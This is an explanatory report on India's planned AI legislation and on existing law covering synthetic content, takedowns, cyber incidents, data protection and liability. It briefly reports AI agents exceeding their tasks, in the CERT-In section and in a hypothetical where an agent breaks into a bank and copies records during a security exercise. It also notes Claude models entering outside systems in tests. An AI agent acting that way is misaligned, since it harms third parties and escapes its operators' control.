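# India's planned AI rules on liability, safety and intellectual property

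## What India's government is planning and how the plan took shape

India has no Act of Parliament specifically for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies that build or sell AI systems there are subject to general laws on online services, personal data, consumer protection and crime, and to the regulators of particular industries such as banking. In 2026 the central government's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) began preparing rules specifically for AI. It intends to publish a consultation paper, collect comments and then draft legislation. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December 2026, according to Hindustan Times, so most of what the public knows about its contents comes from officials talking to journalists.

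On 24 November 2026, the Indian news broadcaster NDTV reported the fullest outline of the plan, citing unnamed officials. They described four pillars. One is support for companies that develop AI, particularly with intellectual property and access to computing capacity, including the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train models. Another is filling gaps in existing law. The government would use current rules against deepfakes, impersonation and misrepresentation where they apply, and look for areas that need new provisions. The other two are a liability framework, to settle who is accountable when an AI system causes harm, and testing standards for judging whether a system is safe and reliable.

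The same officials told NDTV that the government is considering an AI safety institute, which could build up testing skills and expertise on the risks of advanced models. An institute of that name already exists under the IndiaAI Mission, the government's funding programme for AI. The officials also said that MeitY was vetting the consultation paper internally, and that it would go to other ministries and then to the public before legislation was drafted.

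All of this is reported intention. The plan has no legal force, and MeitY has not yet formally proposed it. Officials have also described it differently from one month to the next.

### The bodies behind the plan and the instruments open to them

Ashwini Vaishnaw heads MeitY and is also the minister for railways and for information and broadcasting. S. Krishnan is the ministry's secretary, its most senior civil servant. Two bodies created in April 2026 advise and coordinate.

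The AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), an interministerial body, has ten members, according to MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), an office memorandum of 13 April. Vaishnaw chairs it and the minister of state for electronics and IT is vice-chair. The others are the government's principal scientific adviser and chief economic adviser, the chief executive of the state think tank NITI Aayog, the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and the MeitY secretary. Its terms of reference include coordinating AI policy across government and studying "regulatory gaps, and need for legal amendments". They also cover a good deal of labour economics, such as sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".

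The Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) advises the AIGEG, and neither body can make law. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) names the MeitY secretary as chair. The members include two academics, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras and Rajat Moona, director of IIT Gandhinagar, and representatives of three industry bodies: Nasscom (software and services), the Data Security Council of India, and the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology. The committee tracks new AI capabilities and policy developments in other countries, and briefs the AIGEG on them.

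India's government can use Acts, rules or guidelines, which differ in legal force. An Act is a statute that both houses of Parliament have passed and the President has approved. Many Acts authorise a ministry to fill in the detail through rules. Rules are legally binding, and a ministry can change them without a new bill, but a court can strike them down if they exceed the powers granted by the parent Act. MeitY took this route in February 2026, when it amended the 2021 intermediary rules (the IT Rules), which it had made under the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act). *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column by Nadkarni for a privacy professionals' association, explained that the amendment took effect on 20 February and requires online platforms to detect, label and restrict harmful AI-generated content. Guidelines are not binding, so a company that ignores them breaks no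 law unless an Act or rule forbids what it did.

The four pillars would therefore need different instruments. MeitY could publish testing standards as guidance now, but it would need a statute to compel tests or to impose a form of liability that no current Act provides for.

The planned rules would also have to specify whom they bind. Indian policy documents distinguish the developer, who builds an AI system, from the deployer, who offers it or applies it in a service, and from the user. If a bank uses another company's language model in its customer helpline, the model company is the developer, the bank is the deployer and the customer is the user. A company that runs its own chatbot is both developer and deployer. The IT Act defines none of these roles. Its central category is the intermediary, a service that receives, stores or transmits electronic records on behalf of others. This category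 includes telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, and Parliament wrote it before there were systems that produce content themselves.

### From "not considering" to "the time has come"

In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, Vaishnaw told the lower house of Parliament in a written reply that the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", according to Business Standard's *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). He acknowledged ethical concerns and risks, and pointed to efforts to standardise responsible practice. By 11 December 2024 the minister had softened, telling the same house that the government was "open to the idea" of an AI law but that it would take a good deal of consensus, according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

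Meanwhile, a sub-committee under the principal scientific adviser drafted a report on AI governance. MeitY released the draft for comment in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July 2025 the ministry appointed an eleven-member committee, chaired by Ravindran, to work through the responses. The result was Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues' *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which MeitY issued on 5 November 2025. The guidelines remain the government's main published statement on AI governance.

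The Governance Guidelines are not binding. They begin with seven principles, or sutras, adapted from a Reserve Bank of India committee: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; systems that people can understand; and safety, resilience and sustainability. The third has attracted the most notice because it puts responsible innovation ahead of caution when other things are equal. The guidelines then make recommendations on infrastructure, training, regulation, risk, accountability and institutions, including a graded approach to liability. The drafting committee also favoured what Indian officials call a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build a legal requirement into the system itself, for example by adding a watermark that identifies an image as AI-generated.

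The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given its current assessment of the risks. Existing Acts could deal with many harms if authorities enforced them consistently, and targeted amendments could deal with the rest. The committee's action plan had three stages, without calendar dates. In the short term, the government would set up governing bodies, analyse gaps in the law, propose amendments and develop liability regimes. Common standards, amended laws and trials of sandboxes (controlled settings in which companies test systems before wider release) would follow in the medium term, and new laws for emerging risks would come in the final stage.

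Most of the plan that NDTV described a year later is already in that document. The action plan covers gap-filling, liability and standards, and the committee also raised copyright and computing capacity. The main change since November 2025 is that legislation has moved up from the long-term part of the schedule. The committee had allowed for this, since its advice against a separate law depended on an assessment of risk that could change.

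For some months the government saw no immediate need for a new AI law. On 16 December 2025 the secretary, Krishnan, told an industry meeting that "my own inclination always is to avoid putting in a new law", but added that the government would act if the technology caused harm, according to The Week's *Govt prefers existing laws over new regulations to govern AI* (2025). Three days later the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, formally told the upper house that India did not need a new "horizontal" AI law, meaning one that applies across all sectors, at that stage, according to Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). Prasada also confirmed that the Governance Guidelines created no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. This is at odds with the release's headline assurance about high-risk systems,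 since any restriction has to come from existing laws. As late as 15 February 2026, Press Information Bureau's explainer *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) still listed new laws as a long-term step.

When the government formed the AIGEG in April 2026, it adopted one of the committee's recommendations with changes. Ravindran and colleagues had proposed a group under the principal scientific adviser, with seats for the home and external affairs ministries and for regulators such as the Reserve Bank and the securities regulator SEBI. MeitY put its own minister in the chair, added economic officials and a mandate on jobs, and left out the regulators. Nadkarni noted that their absence had raised questions about how comprehensive the arrangement was. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* traces the group's economic side to a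 separate source, the government's Economic Survey, which had called for an authority to align AI deployment with labour market conditions.

The tone of official briefings changed within a week of the announcement. On 20 April unnamed officials told Business Standard that the new group would work on a legal framework for every company offering AI tools in India. One of them called Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that had shown it could break into older software systems, "just the start", and expected all companies in the field to match it within two or three years. On 23 June the newspaper reported, again citing unnamed officials, that the AIGEG was working on both an AI risk framework and a proposed AI law. The framework would list dos and don'ts for AI tools, establish a sandbox, and set parameters for companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose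 systems. It would also give the central government emergency powers to order a particular tool or service to stop. No one has published either document, and the officials quoted in November did not mention the emergency powers.

Vaishnaw publicly announced the change of policy on 8 October 2026, at the launch of a World Bank report on AI in New Delhi. "Time has come for AI regulation," the minister said, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Vaishnaw said the consultation paper would appear within 30 days and cover safety, humanity, skilling, inclusivity and harms. Business Standard reported the minister as saying that a law alone could not regulate AI and that industry would have to do most of the regulating. Vaishnaw went further the same day, saying that "a decision has been made on how AI will be regulated", according to Financial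 Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

The World Bank had advised relying first on voluntary standards and existing laws. Krishnan said this resembled India's earlier position, but that times had changed since the Bank wrote its report, with existential risks now "laid out far more explicitly". He added that the paper would take up some threats that had not yet been addressed.

On 23 October Vaishnaw gave the clearest reason so far for legislating, telling a conference in Delhi that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold when we should come up with a law", Hindustan Times reported. The minister spoke of keeping agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), models and outcomes under human control, and of needing a way to stop systems that go out of control. The remark about stopping systems is the closest on record to the emergency powers reported in June. Vaishnaw gave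 no details of a regulator, penalties or a date for a bill. NDTV Profit's *AI Law In The Works* (2026) notes that the minister also did not specify whether the government would introduce a dedicated AI Act or amend existing Acts.

### Conflicting accounts since mid-November

That question is still open, and later reports differ on it. NDTV Profit, a business news channel, published one account on 16 November, and NDTV's outline followed on 24 November. A day later, Krishnan answered a reporter's question at a product launch, and Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon* reported his remarks. Hindustan Times spoke to two MeitY officials for its report of 6 December.

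| Date (2026) | Outlet | Form of the rules | Stage | Who spoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | NDTV Profit | A draft AI law, perhaps with separate safety requirements for the most powerful models | Draft law in its final stages; legislation possible in the Budget Session | Unnamed sources |
| 24 November | NDTV | Existing law first, new provisions for the gaps, no standalone regime at the outset | Paper in internal vetting; drafting to follow public consultation | Unnamed officials |
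| 25 November | Asianet Newsable | Not discussed | Paper in its final stages, release "shortly" | Krishnan, by name |
| 6 December | Hindustan Times | Broad principles, with detailed rules left to sector regulators | Paper under revision, no release date | Two unnamed MeitY officials |

The sources for the first report were most likely describing the consultation paper, because a law could not have been nearly finished on 16 November if its drafting is to begin only after a public consultation that has not started. Krishnan used the same phrase, "final stages", about the paper nine days later, and NDTV Profit itself expected formal legislation only after the consultation. A working draft of a bill may also exist, since officials mentioned one in June, but no public source confirms it.

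The disagreement over form is partly about wording. An Act that amends the IT Act is also legislation, so Vaishnaw could keep the promise of "a law" while the government avoids a standalone regime, at least at first. The description of 6 December would fit either an amendment or a standalone law. One of the MeitY officials compared the idea to cybersecurity, where a national emergency response team, CERT-In, works alongside separate teams for individual sectors. A similar structure for AI would give a large role to the sector regulators that have no seat on the AIGEG. It is also hard to see how it would accommodate the special requirements for powerful models mentioned on 16 November, because one frontier model may serve banks, hospitals and schools at once and does not fall under any single regulator.

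Statements from named sources establish only that a consultation paper is coming, that the minister believes the risks now justify a law, and that the law should keep people in control of AI systems. Reports of the liability framework, the testing standards, the possible new institute and the Budget Session timetable all rely on unnamed officials. The liability and testing proposals have a published precedent in the Governance Guidelines, but the timetable does not have one.

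### The delay

Vaishnaw's 30 days ran out on 7 November. A month later one of the MeitY officials told Hindustan Times that the paper was nearly ready but the ministry kept having to update it: "we get the paper ready and some more developments happen". The official said the paper now had to cover matters that had arisen in the previous three or four days, and mentioned advanced models and encryption.

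The newspaper linked this to several events abroad. On 30 November Anthropic published research on post-quantum encryption, which is meant to protect data from future quantum computers. An unreleased Claude model had found a new way for a quantum computer to attack the underlying mathematics, though the company said this did not put encryption in use today at risk. On 2 December American security agencies called for a faster move to post-quantum systems, after AI companies disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The same week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would hold back its next model until it had adequate safeguards.

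These events can explain a revision in December, but not why the paper missed a deadline that had passed more than three weeks before the first of them. The only explanation offered for that is the official's more general complaint about the pace of change. The pace will remain a problem, since AI will keep changing while ministries and the public comment. The official seemed aware of this, saying that India could not have a law "at standstill". The second official called the paper an outline of the areas the ministry wants to examine, which various sectors could add to after its release.

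The delay also tightens the timetable reported in November. Parliament's Winter Session runs only from 21 to 30 December, according to Hindustan Times' *Parliament's shortest winter session since 2014 draws criticism from Opposition leaders* (2026), so a bill this year is unrealistic. The Budget Session normally starts around the end of January and lasts into early April. NDTV Profit's sources thought MeitY might allow 60 days for public comment. If the ministry published the paper in mid-December, comments would close in mid-February. Officials would then have about seven weeks before the session ended to read the comments, finalise a bill, get cabinet approval and introduce it. Neither of the officials who spoke to Hindustan Times would give a date for the paper's release.

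## What existing law already allows the government to do

Until Parliament passes a new law, the government must rely on existing laws, which officials say they want to use wherever they fit. These laws give officials the most power over content. For example, officials can require a platform to remove a fake video within hours. They have much less power over the AI systems that produce such videos, and very little before a company releases a system.

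### The February 2026 rules on synthetic content

The February amendment to the IT Rules created India's first binding obligations specific to AI, according to *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS. These obligations apply only to intermediaries. An intermediary that follows the IT Rules keeps its safe harbour, which protects it from liability for what its users post.

The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered with a computer so that it appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers would probably take for genuine. Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* reproduces the legal test, which is whether the content is or seems "indistinguishable from a natural person" or a real event. Text on its own is not covered,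 so the definition includes a cloned voice of a minister announcing a resignation but not a chatbot's false written report of the same resignation. The minister of state, Jitin Prasada, nonetheless included synthetic text among the threats when he described the amendment to the lower house in August, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

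The law firm Nishith Desai Associates describes the exemptions in *AI-Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026). They cover routine editing such as colour correction, documents and teaching materials prepared in good faith, and changes that only improve accessibility, such as subtitles. Forged certificates and identity papers do not qualify. The firm expects difficulty with satire and re-enactments, because people will disagree about whether a viewer could mistake them for the real thing.

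The rules ban some synthetic content: child sexual abuse material, intimate images that the person shown did not agree to, forged documents, material on preparing or obtaining explosives and arms, and deceptive depictions of real people or events. A service that lets users create or share synthetic content must take reasonable technical measures, including automated tools, to keep out the banned material. It must label other synthetic content with a visible notice on images and video, or a spoken notice at the start of audio recordings. Where feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata that identifies the service used to make the content. MeitY's draft of October 2025 would have required the label to cover at least a tenth of the content, but the final rules only require it to be prominent.

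Before publishing an item, social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the uploader whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label the item if it is synthetic.

The amendment also shortened the deadlines for unlawful content of every kind, synthetic or not. Nishith Desai Associates compare the old limits with the new ones:

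| What the intermediary receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a government notice to remove unlawful content | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nude, sexual or impersonating content, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A user's request to remove most other kinds of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other user complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

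The amendment sets no fines of its own. An intermediary that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, and a court can then hold it liable for the content if someone brings a case. CMS describes this as indirect enforcement. A large platform fails in its duties if it "knowingly" allows banned or unlabelled synthetic content, or fails to act on it. The rules do not define knowledge or say whether a platform loses protection when its detection tool misses something. A cautious company therefore has good reason to label too much and to comply with notices before examining them.

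Removals have risen steeply since the change. Meta restricted 5.44 million posts and accounts in India for alleged breaches of local law between January and June 2026, up from about 41,400 in the previous six months, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Google received 4,006 official takedown requests in the same period, up from 2,483. Google's much smaller rise suggests that more requests alone do not explain Meta's jump. Automation may explain more of it, because Rule 4(4), which MeitY also amended in February, requires large platforms to detect and restrict copies of material they have already removed on government or court orders. Neither company's figures break down removals by legal power, so the cause remains uncertain.

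The legal news site LiveLaw has challenged that rule in the Delhi High Court, after Meta blocked two of the site's Instagram videos about Supreme Court proceedings within 15 minutes of upload. The court will next hear the case on 18 January 2027, according to NDTV's *On Automated Content Takedowns, Delhi High Court Seeks Response From Centre, Meta* (2026).

### Takedown notices and blocking orders

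Under Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, the government can notify an intermediary that a particular item is unlawful, and the intermediary then has three hours to remove it. If it leaves the item up, it loses its safe harbour under section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act and can be liable for the content. MeitY changed the procedure in October 2025 to add transparency, accountability and safeguards, according to its notice *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025).

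Courts enforce those safeguards. On 5 October 2026 the Punjab and Haryana High Court quashed a notice that had led Meta to block a news company's Facebook page, because the police officer who issued it was too junior. The court also held that affected users must receive a copy of the notice so they can challenge it. On 30 November MeitY asked platforms to inform users of who had ordered a removal and under which provision, Hindustan Times reported.

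Section 69A of the IT Act gives the central government the stronger power to order an intermediary or a government agency to block public access to information on any computer. The government must record its reasons in writing and can act only to protect India's sovereignty and integrity, its defence, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries or public order, or to prevent incitement to serious offences connected with these. Disobeying an order is a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. Blocking rules from 2009 provide for review by a committee of officials and keep the orders confidential.

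Section 69A is the closest thing in current law to a power to shut down an AI service. The government used it in June 2020 to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and could probably block a chatbot's website or app in the same way. But such an order would only cut off public access in India. It could not make the developer test or repair the model, and it would do little about a model that users had already downloaded. The permitted grounds also leave out fraud, defamation and consumer safety, so the government could block a service that caused those harms only if the service also threatened, for example, public order.

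Opponents of the takedown notices say the notices are blocking orders without the safeguards. X Corp, which runs the social network X, argued in the Karnataka High Court that only section 69A lets the government order content offline, and that section 79 merely sets the conditions for safe harbour. A single judge dismissed the challenge in September 2025 and X Corp appealed, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *SC stays HC proceedings on pleas challenging Sahyog Portal, IT Rules* (2026) reported that petitioners in these cases say Sahyog, the Home Ministry's portal for sending notices to platforms, bypasses section 69A's procedure and gives users no warning.

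On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court paused the cases in the Karnataka and Bombay High Courts while it considered a government request to hear them together. It already had before it a separate group of petitions led by one that the Software Freedom Law Centre filed in 2025. Choudhury reports in *The more senior advocates we designate, the more adjournments and pass-overs happen* that the judges adjourned it on 30 November. Platforms therefore have to obey the three-hour rule for now, although its legal basis is unsettled.

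### Reporting cyber incidents to CERT-In

Section 70B of the IT Act makes CERT-In, the national cyber response team, responsible for handling cyber incidents and allows it to issue binding directions. Under its directions of 28 April 2022, companies must report an incident within six hours of noticing it. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to computer systems and attacks on AI applications. Ignoring a direction is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine or both.

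CERT-In repeated the six-hour duty in June 2026 in guidelines for software vendors, cloud companies and other technology suppliers. The guidelines advise these suppliers to use AI tools when searching for vulnerabilities and to disclose serious ones immediately to CERT-In and affected organisations, according to Mondaq's *Data Privacy, AI, And Technology Newsletter* (2026).

Unnamed MeitY sources said in September that the reporting duty already covers AI agents that go beyond their assigned tasks, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that the ministry was tightening the timing and content of the reports. Their reading is convincing when an agent enters someone else's system without permission. It is less obvious when an agent makes an unwanted purchase with its own user's account, which may be a costly mistake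 but not a security breach. The reports also only inform the government of incidents after they happen, and Section 70B does not make CERT-In responsible for approving AI models.

### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 applies to "data fiduciaries", meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A company that trains a model on customer records or stores users' chatbot conversations would be one. A data fiduciary needs people's consent or another ground listed in the Act, and it must take reasonable steps to keep the data secure. After a breach, it must report without delay and send an update within 72 hours (Chambers and Partners, *Artificial Intelligence 2026*, 2026). The government can designate "significant" data fiduciaries, which must carry out audits and assess the effects of their processing.

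The Act leaves a large gap for AI because it does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves. A developer can therefore collect a good deal of material from open social media accounts without the account holders' consent.

The Data Protection Board, which enforces the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023, can impose a penalty of up to ₹250 crore (₹2.5 billion) for inadequate security and up to ₹200 crore for failing to report a breach. The money goes to the government, and the Act gives a harmed person no right to compensation. The Act also repeals section 43A of the IT Act, under which people can claim compensation from a company whose negligent security exposes their sensitive personal data.

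MeitY is bringing the Act into force in stages. The provisions that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025 and the next set was due a year later, according to Hindustan Times' *Vaishnaw seeks open discussions with editors on DPDP concerns*. In the original schedule, the main duties, the penalties for breaching them and the repeal of section 43A all take effect in May 2027, eighteen months after the rules. On that timetable, a customer whose records leak in December 2026 can still claim under section 43A, but the Board cannot yet penalise the company for poor security. From May 2027, the Board will be able to impose penalties, but customers will no longer be able to claim under section 43A.

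### Why MeitY cannot simply write more rules

MeitY gave companies ten days to comply with the February amendment. It can move that fast only within the powers the parent Act delegates to it.

MeitY made the synthetic content amendment under two clauses of section 87 of the IT Act, listed in Chambers and Partners' *Government notifies Information Technology Amendment Rules 2026* (2026). One covers the procedure for blocking content, and the other covers guidelines for intermediaries. Neither deals with AI developers as such, so MeitY has to treat a company that generates deepfakes as an intermediary in order to regulate it. The Act's wording, "receives, stores or transmits", quoted in Mondaq's *Is Meta Still Just An Intermediary?* (2026), fits a site that hosts users' videos well. It is a stretch for a company whose own model creates the video, and the clauses offer even less basis for a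 rule requiring safety tests of the model itself.

Rules must also respect the fundamental rights in the Constitution, and MeitY has already lost a case on this. In 2023 it amended the IT Rules to let the government set up a fact-check unit to identify "fake or false or misleading" information online about the central government's business. Platforms that left such content up would lose their safe harbour for it. The comedian Kunal Kamra, the Editors Guild of India and others challenged the rule in the Bombay High Court, where two judges disagreed in January 2024. MeitY then designated the Press Information Bureau's fact-checkers as the official unit, but the Supreme Court suspended the designation, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court restores Centre's appeal to set up fact-check units* (2026). In September 2024 a third High Court judge sided with the challengers, so the High Court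 struck the rule down.

The High Court found the undefined phrase "fake or false or misleading" vague and overbroad. It held that the rule violated the rights to equality, free expression and the practice of a profession, and could have a chilling effect on users and platforms, according to The Tribune's *SC to hear Centre’s plea against HC verdict on ‘fake news’ rules*. The challengers had also argued that the rule went beyond the IT Act. A new AI Act could remove that objection by giving MeitY powers it now lacks, but Parliament is bound by the same rights, so vague wording would still be open to challenge.

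The Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal in June 2025, after the government failed to correct defects in its filing, and restored it about eight months later. In the latest reported step, on 10 March 2026, the court agreed to hear the appeal but refused to suspend the High Court's ruling while it does so (Hindustan Times, *SC to decide legality of Centre’s Fact-Check Unit, flags content damaging nation*). The rule therefore remains struck down. At that hearing, the government's opponents said the High Court had wanted proper fact-checking rules rather than a clause in a notification (Saxena, 2026, *‘Paramount importance’*).

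Another MeitY proposal, a draft of 30 March 2026, would also test the limits of rule-making by obliging intermediaries to follow the ministry's advisories, codes of practice and guidelines. No earlier rule made safe harbour depend on following them, so platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026). In its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), the Global Network Initiative, an alliance that campaigns for free expression and privacy in the technology industry, objected that MeitY was presenting substantive changes as clarifications. In August an official said the ministry might bring this part of the draft into force separately, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). If it does, MeitY could impose new AI duties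 on platforms by letter, though a court could still consider whether the IT Act allows that.

### Restraining a model's release

Officials say that current law does not let them restrict access to a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the United States restricted access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, on national security grounds, and later lifted the restrictions. Officials told NDTV in October that India could not have done the same. They said the American government had used executive powers in the absence of legislation, which "the Indian system does not allow", and that the Indian government was therefore considering "suitable enabling provisions" for advanced AI.

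Article 19 of the Constitution allows the state to limit citizens' freedom to carry on a business only through a law, and a ministry's instruction is not a law. In March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued an advisory telling platforms to get government permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Critics questioned the advisory's legal basis, and the ministry dropped the permission requirement two weeks later.

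The officials' point is about releasing a service, however. Once the service is public, the government can still block it under section 69A if one of the permitted grounds applies.

### A fake video and an intruding agent

Suppose someone uses an online video generator to fake a bank's chief executive telling customers to move their savings into a fraudulent scheme, and the video spreads on a large social network. This is close to the case MeitY had in mind when it wrote the February amendment. The rules ban the video as a deceptive depiction of a real person, so the generator should have blocked it and the network should have caught it before publication. The chief executive can complain of impersonation, and the network then has two hours to remove the video. A court or an authorised officer can also order its removal within three hours. The police can investigate the person who made it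 for identity theft and cheating under the IT Act, and if criminals used the video for phishing, the bank may have to report the incident to CERT-In.

A section 69A order is less certain because fraud is not one of the permitted grounds, though the government might argue that a run on the bank threatened public order. The data protection Act will not help much if the fraudster worked from interviews that the chief executive had posted publicly. The rules are also much less useful if the fraudster runs a downloaded model on a private computer, because no intermediary is involved in making the video. Platforms can still remove copies, but none of these removal powers returns money to customers who have already transferred it.

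In the second case, a technology company gives an AI agent a security exercise, and the agent breaks into a real bank and copies customer records. Anthropic's Claude models have already done something similar, entering outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, as NDTV noted. The synthetic content rules don't apply, because there is no video to label or remove. The bank, though it is the victim, must report the break-in to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. Once the main data protection duties are in force, the bank must also inform the Board and the affected customers, and it could face a penalty if its security was poor.

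The government has fewer powers over the technology company. Section 69A of the IT Act lets it block public access, but an agent that a company runs internally may not be open to the public. Hacking is a crime under section 66 only if someone acts dishonestly or fraudulently, which will be hard to prove if nobody meant the agent to leave the exercise. CERT-In can give directions on emergency measures during an incident, so it could probably tell a company in India to disconnect the agent. But no provision clearly allows MeitY to make the developer test or fix the model before putting it back into use.

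## Who is liable today when an AI system causes harm

India has no liability law specific to AI, so someone harmed by an AI system has to seek compensation under general law, mainly the *Consumer Protection Act, 2019*, the law of negligence and the law of contract. Indian law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, according to NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law*, so the defendant has to be a person or an organisation. The data protection Act gives victims no right to compensation. It is still largely unclear how the older laws apply to AI. In May 2026, Chambers and Partners knew of no court decision that settled how product liability or negligence applies to AI-enabled products.

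Online companies may also have safe harbour, a defence that can end a case before the court asks whether the company did anything wrong.

### Safe harbour for services that generate content

Under the *Information Technology Act, 2000* (Income Tax Department text), an intermediary can be a business that carries or stores a record for others, or one that provides "any service with respect to that record". The definition applies record by record, so a company can be an intermediary for some content and not for the rest. A social network that also runs a chatbot is an intermediary for its users' posts, but it may not be one for the chatbot's answers.

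Section 79 of the *Information Technology Act, 2000* grants safe harbour only for third-party information. To qualify, an intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries other people's information, or avoid initiating the transmission, selecting who receives it, or selecting or modifying the information. In both cases it must also exercise due diligence and follow the IT Rules. It loses protection if it helped to bring about the unlawful act, or if it does not promptly remove unlawful material after receiving a government notice or gaining "actual knowledge" of the material.

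In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court narrowed an intermediary's "actual knowledge" to knowledge that a court has ordered content removed. Court orders and government notices must also stay within the constitutional grounds for limiting speech. The judges reasoned that companies such as Google and Facebook could not be expected to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. Someone defamed by a post therefore cannot usually make the platform liable just by writing to it, although the IT Rules separately require the platform to deal with complaints.

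These conditions are difficult to apply to a service that writes its own content. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a local doctor, and it falsely replies that she lost her licence for fraud. If the doctor sues, the company can argue that the user started the exchange and was the only person to receive the answer. It can also point out that the definition of an intermediary includes search engines, which select and rank other people's material. But the company's own model generated the false sentence, which is hard to reconcile with the rule against selecting or modifying information. Khaitan & Co's *AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) raises similar doubts about generative models generally. The company would have a better argument if the chatbot had accurately quoted a defamatory web page.

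A company that only hosts someone else's AI tool has a stronger claim to safe harbour. An article on Mondaq argues that a platform may remain an intermediary if a third party independently develops and operates the tool, and distinguishes this from a platform that runs its own AI. On this view, an app store that lists a chatbot could keep its safe harbour even if the chatbot's developer had none.

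The government has not taken a general position. In July 2026 the minister of state, Jitin Prasada, told the lower house that whether an AI service counts as an intermediary depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). He had also been asked whether the government planned separate guidelines for services that generate content. In his reply, as ANI reported it, he did not promise any.

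The Calcutta High Court considered whether ChatGPT is an intermediary but did not settle the question. IndiaMart, an online marketplace for businesses, complained that ChatGPT left its listings out of answers while linking to other platforms. It argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and therefore had a duty under the IT Rules not to discriminate. On 20 May 2026 Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused an interim order. The judge called ChatGPT's status "a complicated and vexed question" that needed a trial with expert evidence, according to SCC Online's *Is ChatGPT an Intermediary or an Originator Under India's IT Act?* (2026).

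SCC Online also attributes a much firmer statement to the court, that ChatGPT is not an intermediary and that its answers are those of an "originator", the IT Act's term for someone who generates or sends a message. Since the judge left the question for trial, this is at most a provisional view. A trial now looks unlikely. On 17 November two judges dismissed IndiaMart's appeal after its lawyer told them that the parties had settled out of court (Basak, 2026, *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*).

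IndiaMart wanted ChatGPT to be treated as an intermediary because intermediaries have legal duties, while a company facing the doctor's claim would want that status for its safe harbour protection. If courts decide that chatbots are originators, their suppliers will not have to follow the intermediary rules but will lose safe harbour. The suppliers would not automatically be liable, since the doctor would still have to prove defamation.

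### Product liability under the Consumer Protection Act

The Consumer Protection Act, 2019 allows a consumer to claim compensation for harm from a defective product, even without a contract with the company that made it. Consumer commissions at district, state and national level hear these cases. A claimant normally has two years to file. The grounds depend on the defendant's role:

| Defendant | Grounds for liability | A possible AI case |
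|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (section 84) | A manufacturing defect, a defective design, a departure from specifications, a broken express warranty, or inadequate instructions or warnings | A household robot injures a toddler because its vision model does not recognise small children |
| Company that services the product (section 85) | Faulty or inadequate service, negligence, withheld information, inadequate warnings, or a broken warranty or contract term | A maintenance company's software update disables the robot's collision sensor |
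| Seller that is not the manufacturer (section 86) | Substantial control over design or testing, a modification that caused the harm, a broken warranty of its own, careless inspection, failure to pass on warnings, or a manufacturer that is unknown or out of legal reach | A shop imports the robot from a manufacturer that Indian courts cannot reach |

None of the grounds for holding a manufacturer liable mentions negligence. The Act specifically makes a manufacturer liable for breaking an express warranty even if it was not negligent. This should make a claim against a manufacturer easier than a negligence claim, but the claimant still has to prove a defect.

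The Act defines a defect as a shortcoming in the quality or standard that a law or contract requires, or that the trader claims for the product. India has no compulsory performance standard for most AI systems, so claimants will often have to rely on the contract or the advertising. A company that promised 98% accuracy is easier to sue than one that promised "smart assistance". Even then, one wrong answer proves little, because a system that is 98% accurate still gets one case in fifty wrong. Chambers and Partners suggest that biased or inadequate training data could amount to a defect. A claimant would probably need test results across many cases to prove such a defect.

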